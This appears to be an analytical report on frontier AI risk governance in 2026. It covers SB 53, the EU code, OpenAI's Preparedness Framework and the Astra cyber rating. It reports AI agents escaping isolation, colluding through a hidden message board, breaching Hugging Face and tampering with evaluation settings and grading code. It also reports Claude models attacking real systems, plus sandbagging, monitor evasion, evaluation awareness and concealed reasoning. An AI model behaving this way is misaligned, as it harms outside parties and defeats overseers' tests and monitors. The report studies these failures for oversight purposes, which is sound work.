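California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it at least once a year. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

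The act covers smaller disasters than Anthropic's policy, which is mainly about threats to humanity or to global stability. The act includes a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A developer could therefore have a risk that belongs in its filings to California but not in its public risk report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that may pose systemic risks, normally before they release the model. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a change in the model's abilities. For their most capable models, they must also update it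 at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

The code comes closer than SB 53 to restoring a requirement to stop when risk is too high. It generally calls for independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must restrict, withhold or withdraw a model that exceeds it. But each company proposes its own level, so the strength of this requirement depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject one that is too lenient.

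## OpenAI's capability thresholds and the 2026 breaches during testing

OpenAI still uses capability thresholds of the kind that Anthropic largely gave up in February 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached its highest level for hacking ability. Two months earlier, other OpenAI models, which it had not placed at that level, had broken into another company's systems during a test.

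### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could plausibly lead to such harm and that it thinks it can measure, and it sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
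| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Does the same for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal |
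| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and protection against theft while OpenAI is still developing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework doesn't specify the Critical safeguards. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI specifies them, OpenAI must "halt further development", but it expected to update the framework before that happened. The framework's first version, from December 2023, banned further development of any model whose risk was still critical after safeguards.

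OpenAI studies five more abilities without setting thresholds for them. One is sandbagging, which means performing worse in a test than in real use. Another is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that monitor the model.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every new frontier model before release. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results and can ask for slower tests by human experts. OpenAI treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

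Staff then write a safeguards report that lists the ways the harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the residual risk. This covers much of what a register entry needs. But the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without setting a numerical threshold.

The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee decides and accepts the residual risk. The same person appoints the panel's members for a year at a time and can decide without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

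### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
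| 18 August | The largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| Mid-November | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its test of both models |

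OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacking known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

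*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, and that neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Both models did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what a model will be able to do next. It is also debatable whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" hardened systems. OpenAI had to use judgement and chose the stricter rating.

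AISI, a British government body, later tested both Astra models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers gave the network strong security controls and planted no route into it. The run counts and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

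| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95% probability that it would succeed on this network at least 79% of the time. The test had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's ability but little evidence of what a customer could do with the released version.

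AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating, but they came three months after OpenAI released the first of the two models. The threshold had an effect much earlier, on 7 August, when OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, although it still only suspected that the model was Critical. Acting on "cannot rule out" is like using a gate on the upper bound, because doubt alone is enough to trigger the safeguard.

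OpenAI's compliance with its own rule is harder to judge. It held back some training but continued smaller-scale work, and it restarted a large run four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. Whether that broke its promise to halt depends on whether the safeguards it devised in August counted as the missing Critical standard, which OpenAI itself decided. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, so a model may well have reached Critical before the promised update.

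### The case for fixed thresholds

A capability threshold shifts the burden of proof from employees who want a delay to those who want to go ahead. OpenAI set its threshold in April 2025, before anyone knew what the consequences of delaying Astra would be, so an employee who wanted a delay only had to show that the model might have crossed it. Without the threshold, that employee would have had to persuade colleagues with a nearly finished product that the risk was too high. Anthropic, by contrast, could raise its risk rating in August without being required to act. The threshold and the July breach both contributed to OpenAI's delays.

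A demonstrated ability is also harder to understate than an estimate of risk, because a result such as 12 break-ins in 12 runs contains no uncertain factors to adjust. Suppose a release is worth 10 units to a company and a serious misuse would cost it 1,000, so the company should release the model only if the chance of misuse is below 1%. The honest estimate is 2%, obtained by multiplying three uncertain factors. If the risk's owner lowers each factor by 23%, the estimate falls to 0.9% and the company can release the model, though no single adjustment looks dishonest.

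Outsiders can also check a company's conduct against a public rule. The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* praised the first version of the framework for specifying beforehand how development and release would depend on test results. The author later withdrew most of that praise, apparently because the thresholds were too high, and hoped OpenAI would lower them. A threshold that is too high can be worse than none, because people may take any result below it as reassurance.

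OpenAI's thresholds also allow it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but they require the kind of estimate that a fixed threshold was supposed to avoid.

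The most serious limitation is that a capability threshold measures only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do or what its surroundings allow. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that only the cybersecurity thresholds call for safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The July breach was a failure of this kind, and it involved models that OpenAI had not rated Critical.

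### The July breach and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, with reduced safeguards so the tests would show their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the agents got past controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

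METR, the non-profit evaluator that also reviews Anthropic's reports, investigated in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main goal seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test rather than stealing the answers.

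The likelihood of an escape depends on how many agents are running. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out by itself. A tester who runs one agent 300 times has a 74% chance of seeing no escape, and can then put the upper bound on the chance per agent just under 1%. But if 1,200 agents run together, the chance that at least one gets out is 70%, and if they can communicate, the others can follow. A register entry should therefore give the likelihood per test campaign rather than per agent, and state the number of agents and the links between them.

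The agents also interfered with the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. If agents can change a test's settings, its score is unreliable until somebody has shown that they didn't.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the state counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, and that it wants a court to order safeguards. A court may therefore decide what "sufficiently minimize"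 requires, which the framework left to OpenAI.

A case about foreseeability could also lead companies to leave hazards out of their registers, because a plaintiff can use an entry against a company that did little about the hazard. Companies would have less reason to do this if courts or regulators also treated omitting an obvious hazard as a failure.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

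*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) judged the models' behaviour in these incidents misaligned. The models had been told they were attacking practice targets, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The assessment is credible partly because it is unflattering, when Anthropic could have treated the incidents as setup errors. However, Anthropic was judging its own models, and the assessment does not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported.

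Four incidents are hard to turn into a rate. If each came from one of the 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, the rate would be about one in 35,000. But most of those runs may not have contained a task that would lead a model to attack anything, in which case the rate among runs that did would be much higher. As a denominator, the register needs the number of cybersecurity tests that had a route to the internet, just as it needs the number of school buses that Waymo's cars encountered.

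### A hazard that the frameworks left out

OpenAI's 2025 framework came close to listing harm caused by the test itself. It warned that a model with strong hacking ability and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes or monitoring, but the harm it described was OpenAI losing its ability to track other risks. It did not mention damage to an unrelated company, and the breach was probably far too small to count as severe harm anyway.

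OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. None is specifically about testing, though a breach could fall under loss of control. The eight pathways to catastrophe in Anthropic's February risk report included a model copying itself to outside computers, but not a model damaging outside computers while doing the task a tester gave it.

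The omission is understandable, because these documents treat testing as a safeguard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of three early policies, lists evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities among the ways to manage risk. To draw out those abilities, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best available tools. This improves the estimate of the model's abilities but also makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards it used for customers in July would have prevented the breach, so the model was probably less safe in the laboratory than it would have been in customer use.

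A register could treat "a test harms an outside system" as one hazard with several causes. The safeguards in this table are examples.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get past their isolation | OpenAI, July | Several barriers, so that one failure does not open a way out |
| Testers connect the test to the internet by mistake | Anthropic | An independent check of the connection before each run |
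| A model takes a real system for part of the exercise | Anthropic | A list of permitted targets that software enforces |
| A model finds and uses a configuration error | OpenAI, September | An alarm that stops the run automatically |

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Before July, OpenAI monitored mainly its internal coding agents and largest training runs, and did not monitor every run with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider system OpenAI then introduced. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20%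 as much computing power as the work it monitors.

An hour may be too long. In its fastest run on AISI's network, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a whole hardened company in 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an hour is nearly a fifth of the time it needed. By November the system was faster. EconoTimes reports that work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Output also stops if the control system fails, which is the right default.

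The new controls soon faced a real case. A research model used a configuration error to get some access to the internet, and OpenAI's monitors caught it. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The incident is evidence that the monitoring works and that the isolation still had gaps. An owner should therefore lower the estimated harm per escape but keep the estimated frequency of escapes high. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes isolation as one of several layers of defence.

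OpenAI also built a test from the July incident. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated setting and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI does not give the number of tests beside the result. The upper bound on Astra's attack rate would be 5.7% with 50 tests and 0.6% with 500. A company that has just had a particular failure will also train hard against it, so success on this test may not extend to failures that have not happened yet.

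OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start only after training, although OpenAI has so far published guidelines but no case that outsiders could examine.

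### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports evaluation awareness in a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so a model that behaves well only when observed would pass.

A model can consider that it may be under test without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. The 96% therefore makes the test results less informative, but does not show that the model is worse than those results indicate. Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without misbehaving and considers in 960 of them that it may be under test. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing depends on how much those 960 trials count as evidence.

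| Weight of each trial in which the model suspects a test | Equivalent clean trials | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1/4 | 280 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 40 | 7.0% |

The weight is a judgement, as it was for the headquarters agent's old runs, and here it changes the bound by a factor of more than 20. Even the last row may be too optimistic, because the 40 remaining trials are probably the most ordinary ones, with the least temptation to misbehave, and because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. More trials of the same kind would help little. The owner would do better to make tests more realistic, or to run the same task with and without signs of a test and measure the difference in behaviour.

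A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Anthropic's models attacked real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation, and they gave too little weight to evidence that the systems were real. A model that thinks nothing is real may be careful in a test of its honesty but reckless in a hacking exercise. An owner therefore cannot correct for this by adding a fixed allowance to every estimate, because the estimates may be too high or too low.

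This problem affects tests of ability less when the model succeeds. Whatever a model suspects, it can fail on purpose, but it cannot take over a network if it lacks the ability. AISI's 12 successes are therefore solid evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has the ability. Twelve failures would have been weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, particularly since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Capability thresholds are thus more reliable for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it isn't.

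### When the written reasoning stops showing the behaviour

Developers often look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes how training can make this evidence unreliable. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

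A register that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a 61% improvement. To estimate the total, its owner has to divide that count by the share of shortcuts that the reasoning reveals. If Google's percentages refer to all the shortcuts taken, 100 openly discussed ones corresponded to about 113 in total before the penalty and about 157 after it. Without this correction, the likelihood in the register is too low. The upper bound is also misleading, because collecting more reasoning of the same kind would make a biased estimate look precise. An owner should count actions wherever possible, and treat the share that the reasoning reveals as a separate estimate that expires when training changes.

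The same doubt applies to one of OpenAI's results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's (invented figures), Astra would have half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Astra's better results in tests of its actions suggest that the improvement is at least partly real.

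OpenAI discloses that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. It found no sign that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, which would be worse. The evasions happened mostly because testers had requested them, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. They still reduce the value of a monitor, which comes from multiplying the chance of a harmful action by the chance that the monitor misses it. That second chance rises when the agent is trying to hide the action.

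The tests also change. By 22 September, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) had revised some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the model's published safety documentation. Keeping both sets of results is good practice because a reader who sees only the new ones can mistake an easier test for a safer model.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

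On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Anthropic objects to pausing alone because less careful rivals would carry on, and a shared limit would address that objection.

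OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, and over *N* words

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

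Any company can calculate the measure with few resources. It changes gradually, so a model is unlikely to reach its limit, as the Astra models did with AISI's hardest network. The model also does not have to choose how to act during the measurement, so evaluation awareness should affect the result less.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make an agent much better at finding software flaws, for example, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company could therefore continue it and stay within the limit while its agents became more dangerous.

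Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit but weaker against using it as one of several review triggers, because a large fall in perplexity would still be a good reason to repeat the dangerous-capability tests. Perplexity cannot supply the likelihood in a register entry, because it does not depend on what a model is connected to. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had the same perplexity on a computer with no network connection.
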